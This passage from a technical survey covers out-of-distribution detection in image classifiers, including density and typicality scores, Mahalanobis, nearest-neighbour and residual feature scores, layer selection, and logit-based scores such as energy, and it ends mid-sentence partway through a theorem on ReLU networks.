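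Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore flag likelihoods that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. For a batch of *M* inputs, where *M* can be 1, the score is

$$s(x_1,\dots,x_M) = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p_\theta(x_m) \;-\; H\right|$$

*H* is the model's entropy, the average of −log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) over inputs drawn from the model. In practice, using the average over the training data instead worked better. The threshold is a high percentile of the scores of many batches of size *M* drawn from held-out ID data. In the 2018 experiment, the training average was 3.386 bits per dimension. The values for house-number images differed from it by 1.00 on average, and those for CIFAR-10 test images by only 0.08.

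The test detected several of the shifts that plain likelihood had missed, but its success on the same pair of image datasets varied drastically between density models. It also misses any OOD batch whose average likelihood is typical of the training data. For example, adding noise to the house-number images until they averaged 3.386 bits per dimension would make them pass the test.

Li and colleagues object that typicality depends on which property of the input we examine. In the example with 3,072 normal numbers, the all-zero input has an atypical length but a typical average. The input (1, 1, …, 1) has exactly the typical length, but its average is 55 standard deviations from the usual value, and neither property is the right one to examine in general.

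### Why a perfect density model is not enough

All these repairs could be ways of coping with imperfect models. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the problem would remain if the model matched the true density exactly. Density is probability per unit of volume, and volume depends on the coordinates used to record the input. Under an invertible change of coordinates *f*, the density becomes

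$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

so it falls where *f* stretches space and rises where *f* squeezes it.

Changing the measurement scale can reverse a ranking of inputs by density. Suppose the logarithm of the light intensity reaching a sensor has a standard normal distribution. The log values 0 and −1 have densities of 0.40 and 0.24, so the second looks more suspicious. On a plain intensity scale, the same two measurements are 1 and 0.37, with densities of 0.40 and 0.66, so the first looks more suspicious.

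Another change of coordinates gives every input the same density. In one dimension, it replaces each value with the share of the distribution below it, which gives a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. In several dimensions, it does this for the first coordinate, then for the second given the first, and so on. Every input then has a density of exactly 1, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can single any out, even though the map is reversible and so loses no information.

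Le Lan and Dinh also prove that changing a single coordinate can give the points almost any ranking by density. In one of their examples, nearly all pixels are some shade of black, about one in a thousand is white and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The black pixels are spread over a volume a thousand times larger than the white ones, so black and white have the same density. A perfect density model flags only the dark grey pixels, while most people would pick out the white ones.

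The argument rests on a principle that Le Lan and Dinh borrow from classification. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after conversion to another file format. They argue that, given unlimited data and a perfect model, a continuous, invertible change of coordinates should likewise never change whether an input is judged anomalous.

Applied in full, this principle rules out far more than density scores. Le Lan and Dinh show that, for any two points in a space of two or more dimensions, some continuous invertible map swaps them while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. If a method's verdict depends only on the training distribution and the input, and must stay the same after the swap, the method has to treat both points alike. Since this holds for every pair of points, the method can never classify one input as normal and another as anomalous. We could conclude that the distribution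 alone never determines what is anomalous, or that the principle is too strong, since no camera or file format swaps two images and leaves the rest in place.

It is harder to reject the weaker principle that the verdict should not depend on arbitrary choices, such as whether light is recorded on a linear or a logarithmic scale. Density violates this principle too, as the sensor example shows. Density can still be useful, but anyone who uses a density threshold has to explain why low density in those particular coordinates should indicate a problem. Pixel values, for example, may be suitable coordinates for finding a faulty camera but not for finding an unfamiliar animal.

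The choice of coordinates is also unlikely to fully explain the failure on house numbers. Digital images take discrete values, and relabelling discrete values does not change their probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their construction does not apply directly to discrete inputs, although the choice of categories still matters. The PixelCNN in the 2018 study still failed, even though it assigned probabilities to discrete pixel values.

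A rival explanation is that the models are inaccurate. If CIFAR-10 and SVHN do not overlap at all, a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would assign zero density to SVHN's house numbers. Le Lan and Dinh correctly reply that even the slightest noise makes the density positive everywhere. But with so little noise, the density at a house number could still be extremely small, so their reply does not rule out inaccurate models as the cause in this case.

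### Density and the ratio that matters

An ideal detector would compute the likelihood ratio *p*(*x*|OOD)/*p*(*x*), which avoids the problem with coordinates because the volume factors cancel. Li and colleagues point out that the ID density *p*(*x*) alone generally gives no information about this ratio.

In the simplest example, ID data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The density model is also normal, with variance 1 and an adjustable mean *μ*. Setting *μ* = 0 fits the ID data perfectly and gives an AUROC of 0.86. Moving *μ* towards −∞ makes the fit arbitrarily bad but raises the AUROC to 0.92, because the score then ranks larger values of *x* as more suspicious.

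That gain depends on knowing that the OOD data lie to the right. If their mean were −2, the perfect model would still reach 0.86 and the bad one would fall to 0.08. The example therefore shows that knowing something about the OOD data helps, but it gives no general reason to prefer a poor density model.

Li and colleagues found a similar mismatch in real networks. They trained normalizing flows of various sizes on celebrity photographs and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. Models that fitted the faces very poorly were also poor detectors, but beyond a certain point a better fit lowered the AUROC. A Diffusion Transformer, a large image generator trained on ImageNet, detected photographs of unfamiliar species fairly well but failed badly on close-up photographs of textures. It had not been trained on the textures but often removed noise from them accurately, so its error stayed low.

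A fine-grained density can also measure the wrong thing. Suppose a training set has as many cats as dogs, but the dogs belong to 1,000 breeds and the cats to only 10. A model that captures the frequency of each breed makes any given dog 100 times less likely than any given cat. This difference doesn't help detect animals that are neither cats nor dogs.

### Moving density estimation from pixels to features

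If density models fail on raw images because they work on pixels, the same kind of model should do better on a classifier's hidden activations. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) tested this by training a diffusion model on the last hidden layer of ResNet-18 classifiers. The paper also proved that density gives the best possible AUROC if OOD inputs are spread uniformly over the space, because *p*(*x*|OOD) is then constant and the likelihood ratio depends only on *p*(*x*). A distribution that is uniform in one set of coordinates is usually not uniform in another, so this result, too, depends on the choice of space.

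The table compares the AUROC of their density score with that of the best of six established detectors that use the same classifiers. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training images | Near-OOD: density | Near-OOD: best of six | Far-OOD: density | Far-OOD: best of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
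| CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

The density score reached an AUROC of 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the pair on which the pixel models had failed. This is good evidence that working in pixel space contributed to that failure. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, however, because the classifier was trained with labels, which the pixel models did not use.

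The ImageNet-200 results show that changing the space is not enough. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small or undertrained for 200 classes. A single normal distribution fitted to the same activations did better, scoring 0.71 on near-OOD and 0.77 on far-OOD images, so the activations contained information that the diffusion model's density did not capture. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, however, the diffusion model beat the simpler density models.

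A better fit does not guarantee better detection in feature space either. Li and colleagues fitted one normal distribution per class to ImageNet features, then deliberately worsened the fit by replacing the measured covariance, step by step, with a trivial one. Detection of unfamiliar ImageNet-like classes improved at every step. Scores based on distances between features avoid fitting a full density model, but many rely on similar assumptions.

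### Using the whole denoising process

Even a good single score cannot show what kind of shift has occurred. A blurred photograph and an unfamiliar animal can get the same score but call for different responses. Jaziri and colleagues address this with DISC, which keeps many measurements from a diffusion model instead of averaging them into one number.

DISC adds noise to an image at 10 or 20 levels and removes it again. At each level, it compares the images before and after denoising using several measures, including squared pixel error, structural similarity, perceptual similarity computed by another network, and texture statistics. It then combines the results into one vector. For ordinary detection, an algorithm fitted only to ID vectors flags unusual ones. To identify the type of shift, DISC trains a small classifier on labelled examples of each type.

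Different measures respond to different shifts. With ImageNet as the training data, squared error had an AUROC of 0.98 on photographs of butterflies but only 0.56 on CIFAR-10 images. One texture measure had an AUROC of 0.64 on the butterflies and 0.96 on CIFAR-10. The full set of measures detected mirror-reversed photographs barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.51.

DISC had an average AUROC of 0.74 across types of shift on ImageNet, compared with 0.65 for the best conventional detector. On CIFAR-10, its average was 0.83, slightly below the 0.84 of the Mahalanobis distance. DISC had a larger advantage in identifying the type of shift on ImageNet, where the classifier chose among five types and was right 62% of the time using DISC's vector and 34% using the combined scores of the conventional detectors. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was about 71% with either. The classifier needs examples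 of every type of shift it is meant to identify, so it can't correctly identify a new one. DISC also takes much more computation than a score from a single pass through a network.

### What input monitors do well

Engineers can monitor inputs without a generative model by recording a camera's usual noise pattern and range of brightness, then flagging images that depart from them. According to Ferreira and colleagues, such checks are good at finding sensor faults and changes in lighting or weather, and engineers have used them to detect water droplets in images for autonomous driving. They are much worse at detecting unfamiliar classes, because a new kind of animal may not change the noise or brightness. Autoencoders are more likely to detect such changes in content, and in a driving simulator they have also detected bad weather before the vehicle made driving errors.

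An input monitor's other main strength is that it does not depend on the network it protects. It needs no access to the network's weights or activations, so a separate team can build and test it. If the network is retrained on the same data, the monitor can stay as it is. It can also raise an alarm before the network has processed the image.

The drawback of this independence is that two networks trained on the same data may learn different features. The classifier may therefore misclassify an image that an autoencoder reconstructs well, or correctly classify one that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. Ferreira and colleagues consider input monitors most suitable when engineers can define the operating conditions clearly and the network is reliable within them. A monitor that flags night-time images is useful if the network works only by day, but it produces mostly unnecessary alarms if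 the network also works at night.

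## Detecting shift in hidden representations

A separate input monitor may learn different features from the network it protects. A detector that uses the network's own activations avoids this problem and is easy to build. Engineers run the training images through the trained network, record the activations *h* at some layer, and measure how far a new input's activations lie from the recorded ones. Common measures of this distance are the Mahalanobis score, the nearest-neighbour score and the residual. They rest on different assumptions about where in-distribution activations lie, and none can use information that earlier layers have discarded.

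### The Mahalanobis score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied the Mahalanobis distance to classifiers by measuring the distance to the nearest class instead of to the overall mean. The calculation starts with the mean activations of the *N<sub>c</sub>* training images in each class *c*:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} h_i$$

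The next step estimates one covariance matrix for all classes together, using each image's deviation from its own class mean:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(h_i-\mu_c)(h_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

The score of a new input is its squared distance to the nearest class mean:

$$s(x) = \min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

Suppose a layer holds only two numbers, and there are two classes with four training images each.

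| Class | Activations of the training images | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1), (4, 3), (2, 1), (2, 3) | (2, 2) |
| 2 | (10, 1), (14, 3), (12, 1), (12, 3) | (12, 2) |

In both classes, the deviations from the mean are (−2, −1), (2, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 1). Averaging their squares and products gives

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

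so a deviation of (*a*, *b*) has a squared distance of *a*² − 2*ab* + 2*b*². Every training image scores 2.

Two new inputs have activations (4, 4) and (4, 0). Both are at a Euclidean distance of 2.83 from the mean of class 1, their nearest class. But (4, 4) scores 4 and (4, 0) scores 20, because the two activations tend to rise together in the training data and (4, 0) breaks that pattern.

The formula follows from assuming that the activations of each class have a normal distribution. With *n* activations, the log density of class *c* is

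$$\log p(h\,|\,c) = -\tfrac12(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c) - \tfrac12\log\det\Sigma - \tfrac n2\log 2\pi$$

If all classes share *Σ*, the last two terms are the same for every class, so only the distance matters. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) explains that separate covariance matrices would require the full expression and much more data. An estimated covariance matrix of *n* activations has no inverse unless there are more than *n* images. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, too few to estimate a separate matrix for a layer of 2,048 activations, but it has more than a million in total, enough for a shared one.

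Lee and colleagues justify the normal distribution by its connection to the softmax. If classes are normal, equally common and share *Σ*, Bayes' theorem gives

$$p(c\,|\,h) = \mathrm{softmax}_c\!\left(\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}h - \tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c\right)$$

which has the same form as a network's last layer. This doesn't prove that the activations are normal, because other distributions lead to the same form.

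In the derivation, the term −½*h*<sup>⊤</sup>*Σ*<sup>−1</sup>*h* cancels from the softmax because it is the same for every class, although it carries much of the information about how far *h* is from all the training data. In the example, (4, 0) has a squared distance of 20 to class 1 and 40 to class 2, so the softmax gives class 1 a probability of 0.99995. But its Mahalanobis score of 20 is ten times that of any training image.

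With a network trained on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis score at the last hidden layer detected SVHN house numbers with an AUROC of 0.94 and an FPR95 of 45%, compared with 0.90 and 68% for the highest class probability.

### When activations are not normal

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) studied why the Mahalanobis score works well on some networks and badly on others. They compared two vision transformers, networks that process an image as a grid of small patches. SwinV2-B was more accurate on ImageNet than ViT-B/16, at 87.1% against 84.5%. Yet its Mahalanobis score performed worse on NINCO, a collection of images from unfamiliar classes, with an FPR95 of 58.2% against 31.3% for ViT-B/16.

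The lengths of SwinV2-B's activation vectors varied widely both within and between classes. If the 1,024 activations were normally distributed within each class, nearly all the vectors of a class would have about the same length. The classes also had different covariance matrices. The variance of a single class in a random direction typically differed from the shared estimate by about 51% in SwinV2-B and 22% in ViT-B/16.

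These differences in length distorted the score. Longer vectors scored as more anomalous whether or not the image was in-distribution, and many OOD images produced short vectors that scored as normal. Single-colour images often scored as normal too, because they activate the network only weakly.

As a remedy, Müller and Hein divide *h* by its length before computing the means and covariance. This reduced the typical difference in variance for SwinV2-B from 51% to 35% and consistently improved detection across 44 ImageNet networks. The best network reached an FPR95 of 18.4% on NINCO. Dividing by length makes any shift that changes only the length of *h* undetectable, but the results suggest that this loss is usually worth accepting.

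Even with a good estimate of *Σ*, dividing by the variance may not help. It gives little weight to even large movements in directions where the training data vary widely, and Anthony and colleagues found that changes in an artefact's colour tend to fall along such directions. Lee and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance worked better than ordinary distance on CIFAR-10, but Li and colleagues got better results on ImageNet features with the trivial covariance mentioned earlier.

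### Distance to the nearest neighbours

Mahalanobis distance can miss an OOD input when a class forms more than one cluster. Suppose half the images in a class have an activation near −3 and the other half near 3. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is about 3, so a typical image has a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 1. An OOD input at 0 has a distance of 0, the most normal score possible, even though no training image is near it.

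Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, avoid fitting a distribution. They divide each activation vector by its length, *z* = *h*/‖*h*‖, and score a new input by its distance to the *k*-th nearest training image:

$$s(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)}\rVert$$

The CIFAR-10 experiments used *k* = 50. Requiring 50 nearby training images instead of one keeps a single odd image from making the region around it look normal.

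The nearest-neighbour score assumes that OOD inputs land far from training inputs and that Euclidean distance is meaningful in the chosen layer, although Sun and colleagues call it free of distributional assumptions. Multiplying one activation by ten for every input changes which images are neighbours, but it would not change the Mahalanobis distance, because *Σ* would change to match. The nearest-neighbour score also depends on dividing each activation vector by its length. Without this step, distances between a standard classifier's activations detected OOD inputs poorly.

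A statistical test rejected normality for every class in the CIFAR-10 network. With thousands of images per class, such a test can reject normality even when the departure from it is small, so the effect of non-normality on detection is more informative. The table gives the FPR95 of three scores from the same network.

| OOD images | Highest class probability | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
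| SVHN (house numbers) | 59.7% | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 45.2% | 67.7% | 18.5% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 54.6% | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Textures | 66.5% | 23.2% | 26.7% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 62.5% | 83.5% | 47.8% |
| Average | 57.7% | 37.9% | 29.2% |

The nearest-neighbour score has the best average, but the Mahalanobis score is better on three of the five collections. The Mahalanobis score fails severely on the other two, LSUN and Places365, which worsens its average. An engineer who has to choose a score without knowing the shift might reasonably prefer the nearest-neighbour score because its worst result is much better.

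Changing the training improved detection more than changing the score did. Sun and colleagues also trained a network with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space and pushes different classes apart. This lowered the average FPR95 to 11.1% for nearest neighbours and 16.5% for a version of the Mahalanobis score.

### The residual outside the main subspace

In-distribution activations often vary mostly within a small number of directions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, measure how far a new input departs from those directions. They first move the origin so that the last layer has no bias term. They then find the *D* directions that account for most of the activation in the training data and place them in the columns of a matrix *P*. The residual is the length of what remains after removing those directions:

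$$s(x) = \lVert h - PP^\top h\rVert$$

A linear autoencoder can be applied to activations instead of pixels, with its reconstruction error as the detection score. This assumes that in-distribution activations lie close to a flat, low-dimensional subspace and that out-of-distribution activations lie farther from it. Like other reconstruction errors, the score can't detect a shift within the subspace, however large.

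The residual can reveal shifts that don't appear in the logits. With 2,048 activations and 1,000 classes, at least 1,048 independent directions have no effect on any logit. A related score uses only the angle between *h* and the directions that do affect the logits. For a network trained on ImageNet, it detected close-up photographs of textures with an AUROC of 0.955, better than the scores based on logits or probabilities. In the single-domain networks described earlier, OOD images usually had extra activation outside the class directions, which is further evidence that directions with no effect on the logits are useful.

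The residual did worse on iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, probably because it ignores which class an input resembles. An unfamiliar plant may have the same general kind of activations as familiar ones and differ only in the details that separate species. ViM therefore combines the residual with information from the logits.

### Which layer to use

All three scores can work at any layer, though most papers use the last hidden one. Later layers lose much of an image's texture and noise and mainly keep what separates the training classes. Early layers should therefore be better for detecting damaged or altered images, and late layers for detecting unfamiliar objects.

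In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish enlarged hearts from collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. They then added a grey square to each test image at a random position and computed the Mahalanobis score after every operation in the network. The score detected the squares best in early layers and poorly in the last hidden layer.

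Replacing the square with a white ring moved the peak to a different depth. Weighting the layers to suit one artefact worsened detection of the other. Anthony and colleagues later summarised the finding more strongly, writing that the best layer for one artefact can be the least effective for another.

To test real shifts, Anthony and Kamnitsas hand-labelled half of the frontal scans in CheXpert, a large public collection. They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs using scans without medical devices, then used scans with pacemakers as OOD inputs. In another test, they trained only on scans of men and used scans of women as OOD inputs. The table gives the AUROC for ResNet-18.

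| Score | Pacemakers | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.584 | 0.570 |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 0.571 | 0.556 |
| Mahalanobis, sum over all layers | 0.645 | 0.643 |
| The same sum without the last hidden layer | 0.714 | 0.703 |
| Mahalanobis, best single layer | 0.751 | 0.722 |

The best layer was after the 51st operation for pacemakers and the 44th for women, so these two shifts conflict less over which layer to use than the artificial artefacts did. The last hidden layer was nearly useless for both. The bottom row is an upper bound because finding the best layer required OOD images.

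The score usually improved just after a ReLU, even though a ReLU can only discard information. This may be because the researchers summarised each layer by averaging every feature map, the grid of values that one filter produces across the image, into a single number. The values (−1, 1, −1, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 0) both average 0. After a ReLU, the averages are 0.5 and 0, so a local disturbance becomes visible.

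Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest running several detectors at different depths and raising an alarm if any of them exceeds its threshold. They split ResNet-18 into four parts and built one detector for each. For pacemakers and women together, the four detectors had a balanced accuracy of 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for the best weighted sum of layers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of OOD inputs caught and the share of ID inputs accepted. The researchers chose the thresholds using the same kinds of shift, so the gain could be smaller on a new kind of shift.

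*Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2025) reduces each layer's activations *a<sub>i</sub>* to one number, log Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *e*<sup>*a<sub>i</sub>*</sup>. On CIFAR-10, as expected, early layers were good at detecting corrupted images, while the best layers for unfamiliar classes were mostly late ones. Choosing the best hidden layer separately for each OOD collection raised the average AUROC from 0.876 to 0.903 on near-OOD images and from 0.912 to 0.960 on far-OOD images, compared with the same score at the logits.

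Guglielmo and Masana again needed OOD data to choose the layer. They also had to choose the direction of the score in hindsight, because OOD inputs scored higher than ID inputs at some layers and lower at others. When they combined all layers without such knowledge, their best method reached only 0.851 on near-OOD and 0.890 on far-OOD images, worse than the logits alone.

Changes in image quality can still show up in a network's late layers. *NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski et al., 2025) compared the last-layer features of clean ImageNet images with those of corrupted copies. Much of the change was the same for every image, as if the corruption had added one fixed vector to all the features. With heavy random noise, the cosine similarity between clean and corrupted features, which is 1 for identical directions, averaged −0.44. Subtracting the average change raised it to 0.51. The network had therefore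 not filtered out the noise, and a detector at the last layer would have a large shift to find.

### When the features lack the information

Choosing a better layer or score cannot help if the network never learned the features that distinguish OOD inputs. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only three CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. A network can separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning anything that separates cats from dogs, and here the features for cats and dogs overlapped heavily.

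For networks trained on ImageNet, even Li and colleagues' oracle, which learns from labelled OOD examples, made errors on unfamiliar classes. These errors fell only slowly as networks and their training datasets grew. With the largest network tested, DINOv2 ViT-G/14, the oracle still fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, a set of classes outside ImageNet. The best of six ordinary detectors did worse than the oracle for every network.

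To remove irrelevant directions, Li and colleagues found the principal components (the directions of greatest variation) of the ID and OOD features together. They kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 components that gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. This selection raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, and for the two vision transformers tested, it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle.

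But the selected components did not transfer to other datasets. In one transformer, the 32 components selected using ImageNet-OOD improved detection of those images but worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist images. Selecting components can still help a lot when an engineer can collect examples of the shift they expect.

### The path through the network

Two images can reach similar activations at the last hidden layer after having quite different activations earlier. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Trajectories Matters*, use the whole sequence of activations as evidence. Their argument starts from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions. If *E* is the last hidden layer and *R* the sequence of earlier ones, the divergence between ID data *P* and OOD data *Q* splits into two parts:

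$$D(P_{R,E}\,\|\,Q_{R,E}) = D(P_E\,\|\,Q_E) + \mathbb{E}_{e\sim P_E}\,D(P_{R|E=e}\,\|\,Q_{R|E=e})$$

The first term on the right is the difference visible at the last layer, and the second is what the earlier layers add. The second term is never negative, but it can be small, and a detector may be unable to use it.

To build their detector, De la Jara and colleagues average each class's activations at every layer, then subtract the predicted class's averages from each image's activations. A small network, trained only on ID images, predicts each layer's remainder from the previous layer's. The path score is the sum of the squared prediction errors, each divided by its usual size. The researchers remove the part of the path score that the last-layer score predicts, then add the rest to the last-layer score with a weight of 0.3, which they fixed in advance.

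They tested 38 networks on four sets of ID images. Adding the path score to Müller and Hein's normalised Mahalanobis score reduced FPR95 in all 76 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and in 55 of the 76 on the two ImageNet sets. The average reduction over all 152 comparisons was 4.3 percentage points. Average FPR95 fell from 24.8% to 19.2% on far-OOD images but only from 42.9% to 40.8% on near-OOD images. An image from an unfamiliar class that resembles a known one tends to follow the known class's path.

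Whether the order of the layers matters is less clear. An image's next layer was easier to predict from its own previous layer than from another image's, so consecutive layers are connected. However, the detector performed about as well when De la Jara and colleagues rearranged the layers into a different fixed order, and predicting earlier layers from later ones was easier than the reverse. The gain was also smaller, at 2.7 points, when the starting score already combined several layers. Much of the benefit may therefore come from using earlier layers at all, rather than from their order. The method adds only about a third of a millisecond of processing time per image.

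### Which score suits which network

Rankings of detectors change so much between papers partly because the papers use different networks. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compares 22 detection scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch with three methods, and on a vision transformer fine-tuned after general pretraining. It uses four sets of training images and grades OOD collections as near, mid or far by their distance from the training images in the features of another network.

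On VGG-13, scores computed from the logits performed best for near-OOD images. For more distant images, the best scores were those that compare activations with the class means or with the boundaries between classes. On the transformer, residuals and reconstruction errors were among the best scores at every distance. The training method changed which score was best in some cases, but not this overall pattern.

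Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate the difference to "neural collapse", in which training shrinks each class towards its mean and aligns the means with the weights of the last layer. The collapse was strong in VGG-13 and weak in the transformer. When the classes are tight and well aligned, distance from a class mean or boundary is informative. In the transformer, more of the variation from pretraining remains outside the class directions, where a residual can measure it.

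They then used eight measurements of collapse to predict which scores would suit a new network, without using any OOD data. They fitted the predictor on VGG-13 and applied it to ResNet-18, where it recommended about 8 of the 22 scores. The best score on this list came closer to the best of all 22 than any single fixed score did, reducing the shortfall by 55% to 80%. A list of eight has an advantage over a single score, but the method also reduced the shortfall by 36% to 65% compared with random lists of the same size. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, it did only about as well as random lists.

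The best score also depends on whether the goal is to detect OOD inputs or classification errors. On both architectures, class probabilities were best at identifying misclassified in-distribution images. In medical imaging, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) likewise found that scores from hidden features were better at detecting OOD inputs but worse at predicting which classifications were wrong. Using these scores to reject inputs can therefore lower the accuracy of the remaining predictions.

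## Detecting shift in the model's outputs

Hidden-layer scores require access to a network's activations and usually a pass over its training data. Output scores require only the logits or probabilities that the network already computes for every input, so they take the least extra computation. However, they can miss out-of-distribution inputs, because a classifier's confidence measures how much higher one known class scores than the others, and that gap can be large even for an input unlike any training example.

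### Four scores from the same logits

Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline is the highest class probability, usually called the maximum softmax probability. Entropy uses all the probabilities and is greatest when they are equal. The maximum logit and the energy score skip the softmax and work on the raw logits. With signs chosen so that a higher score is more suspicious, the four are

$$s_{\text{prob}} = -\max_k p_k, \qquad s_{\text{entropy}} = -\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

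$$s_{\text{logit}} = -\max_k z_k, \qquad s_{\text{energy}} = -\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The largest logit dominates the sum in the energy score, so the last two scores are often close.

The logit vectors (10, 8, 5) and (4, 2, −1) differ by 6 in every entry, so the softmax turns both into the probabilities 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006.

| Score | Logits (10, 8, 5) | Logits (4, 2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability, negated | −0.876 | −0.876 |
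| Entropy | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| Maximum logit, negated | −10 | −4 |
| Energy | −10.13 | −4.13 |

The first two scores treat the inputs as identical, while the other two find the second input more suspicious. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score and showed how it relates to the maximum probability:

$$\log \max_k p_k = s_{\text{energy}} + \max_k z_k$$

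For the first vector, adding the energy and the maximum logit gives −10.13 + 10 = −0.13, the logarithm of the maximum probability, 0.876. An ID input tends to have a low energy and a high maximum logit, so the two terms partly cancel. In a real example from a network trained on CIFAR-10, an ordinary photograph and an SVHN house number had maximum probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

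### Does the softmax lose anything useful?

The usual training loss is −log *p<sub>y</sub>*, where *y* is the correct class. It doesn't change when every logit rises by the same amount, so training doesn't directly control the overall level of the logits. Liu and colleagues argue that training still tends to lower the energy of training inputs, because it raises the correct logit, which usually dominates the sum. They also describe energy as aligned with the density of the inputs. The loss doesn't guarantee this alignment, because adding a different constant to each input's logits leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged but can completely change the ranking by energy.

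Experimental results are also mixed. On the CIFAR-10 network, replacing the maximum probability with energy lowered the average FPR95 over six OOD collections from 51.0% to 33.0%, but raised AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.919. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) instead reports a higher FPR95 for energy (48.3%) than for the maximum probability (37.2%), using a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and a partly different set of OOD collections. Both scores had an AUROC of about 0.90 in that experiment.

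Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* that one reason for such reversals is that the scores treat the runner-up classes differently. For example, changing the logits from (12, 0, 0) to (12, 12, 0) lowers the energy from −12.0 to −12.7, which makes the input look more normal, but it also lowers the maximum probability from almost 1 to 0.5, which makes the input look more suspicious. Which score works better depends on the network. On ResNet-50d, trained on ImageNet, the maximum probability had a lower FPR95 than energy (77.8% versus 86.1%). On MobileNetV3, a smaller network trained on the same classes, energy had the lower FPR95 (64.3% versus 75.0%).

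The common level of the logits, which the softmax removes, may matter less than the table of scores suggests. In tests by Shijo and colleagues on six ImageNet networks, GEN, a score computed from the largest tenth of the probabilities, had an average FPR95 of 50.5%. The maximum logit (54.5%) and energy (56.4%) did worse, although both depend on the common level and GEN does not. Much of the maximum probability's weakness therefore probably comes from using only one of a thousand probabilities, rather than from the softmax.

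### Confidence far from the training data

Suppose a classifier uses only the width *w* of a mole in millimetres. Benign moles in the training data are about 4 mm wide and malignant ones about 8 mm, and the classifier has learned to compute the probability of malignancy as sigmoid(2(*w* − 6)). An 8 mm mole gets a probability of 0.98. If someone types 80 instead of 8.0, the probability of "benign" falls to about 10<sup>−64</sup>. No mole in the training data was anywhere near 80 mm wide, but because the rule is linear, confidence keeps growing with distance from the boundary at 6 mm.

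A deep network can bend this line, but a network built from ReLUs can bend it only a finite number of times. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved what follows from this. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within each region, every ReLU is either on or off, so the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant:

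$$z = Vx + a$$

Now multiply an input *x* by a growing number *α*. The input moves outwards along a straight line. Each region is convex, so the line cannot leave a region and later return to it. It can therefore change regions only finitely many times, and from some *α* onwards it stays in one. If *v<sub>k</sub>* is the row of *V* for class *k*, the gap between the logits of classes *k* and *l* in this last region is

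$$z_k - z_l = \alpha\,(v_k - v_l)\cdot x + (a_k - a_l)$$

For the class with the largest *v<sub>k</sub>*·*x*, every such gap grows in proportion to *α*, so its probability approaches 1.

The theorem has four conditions:

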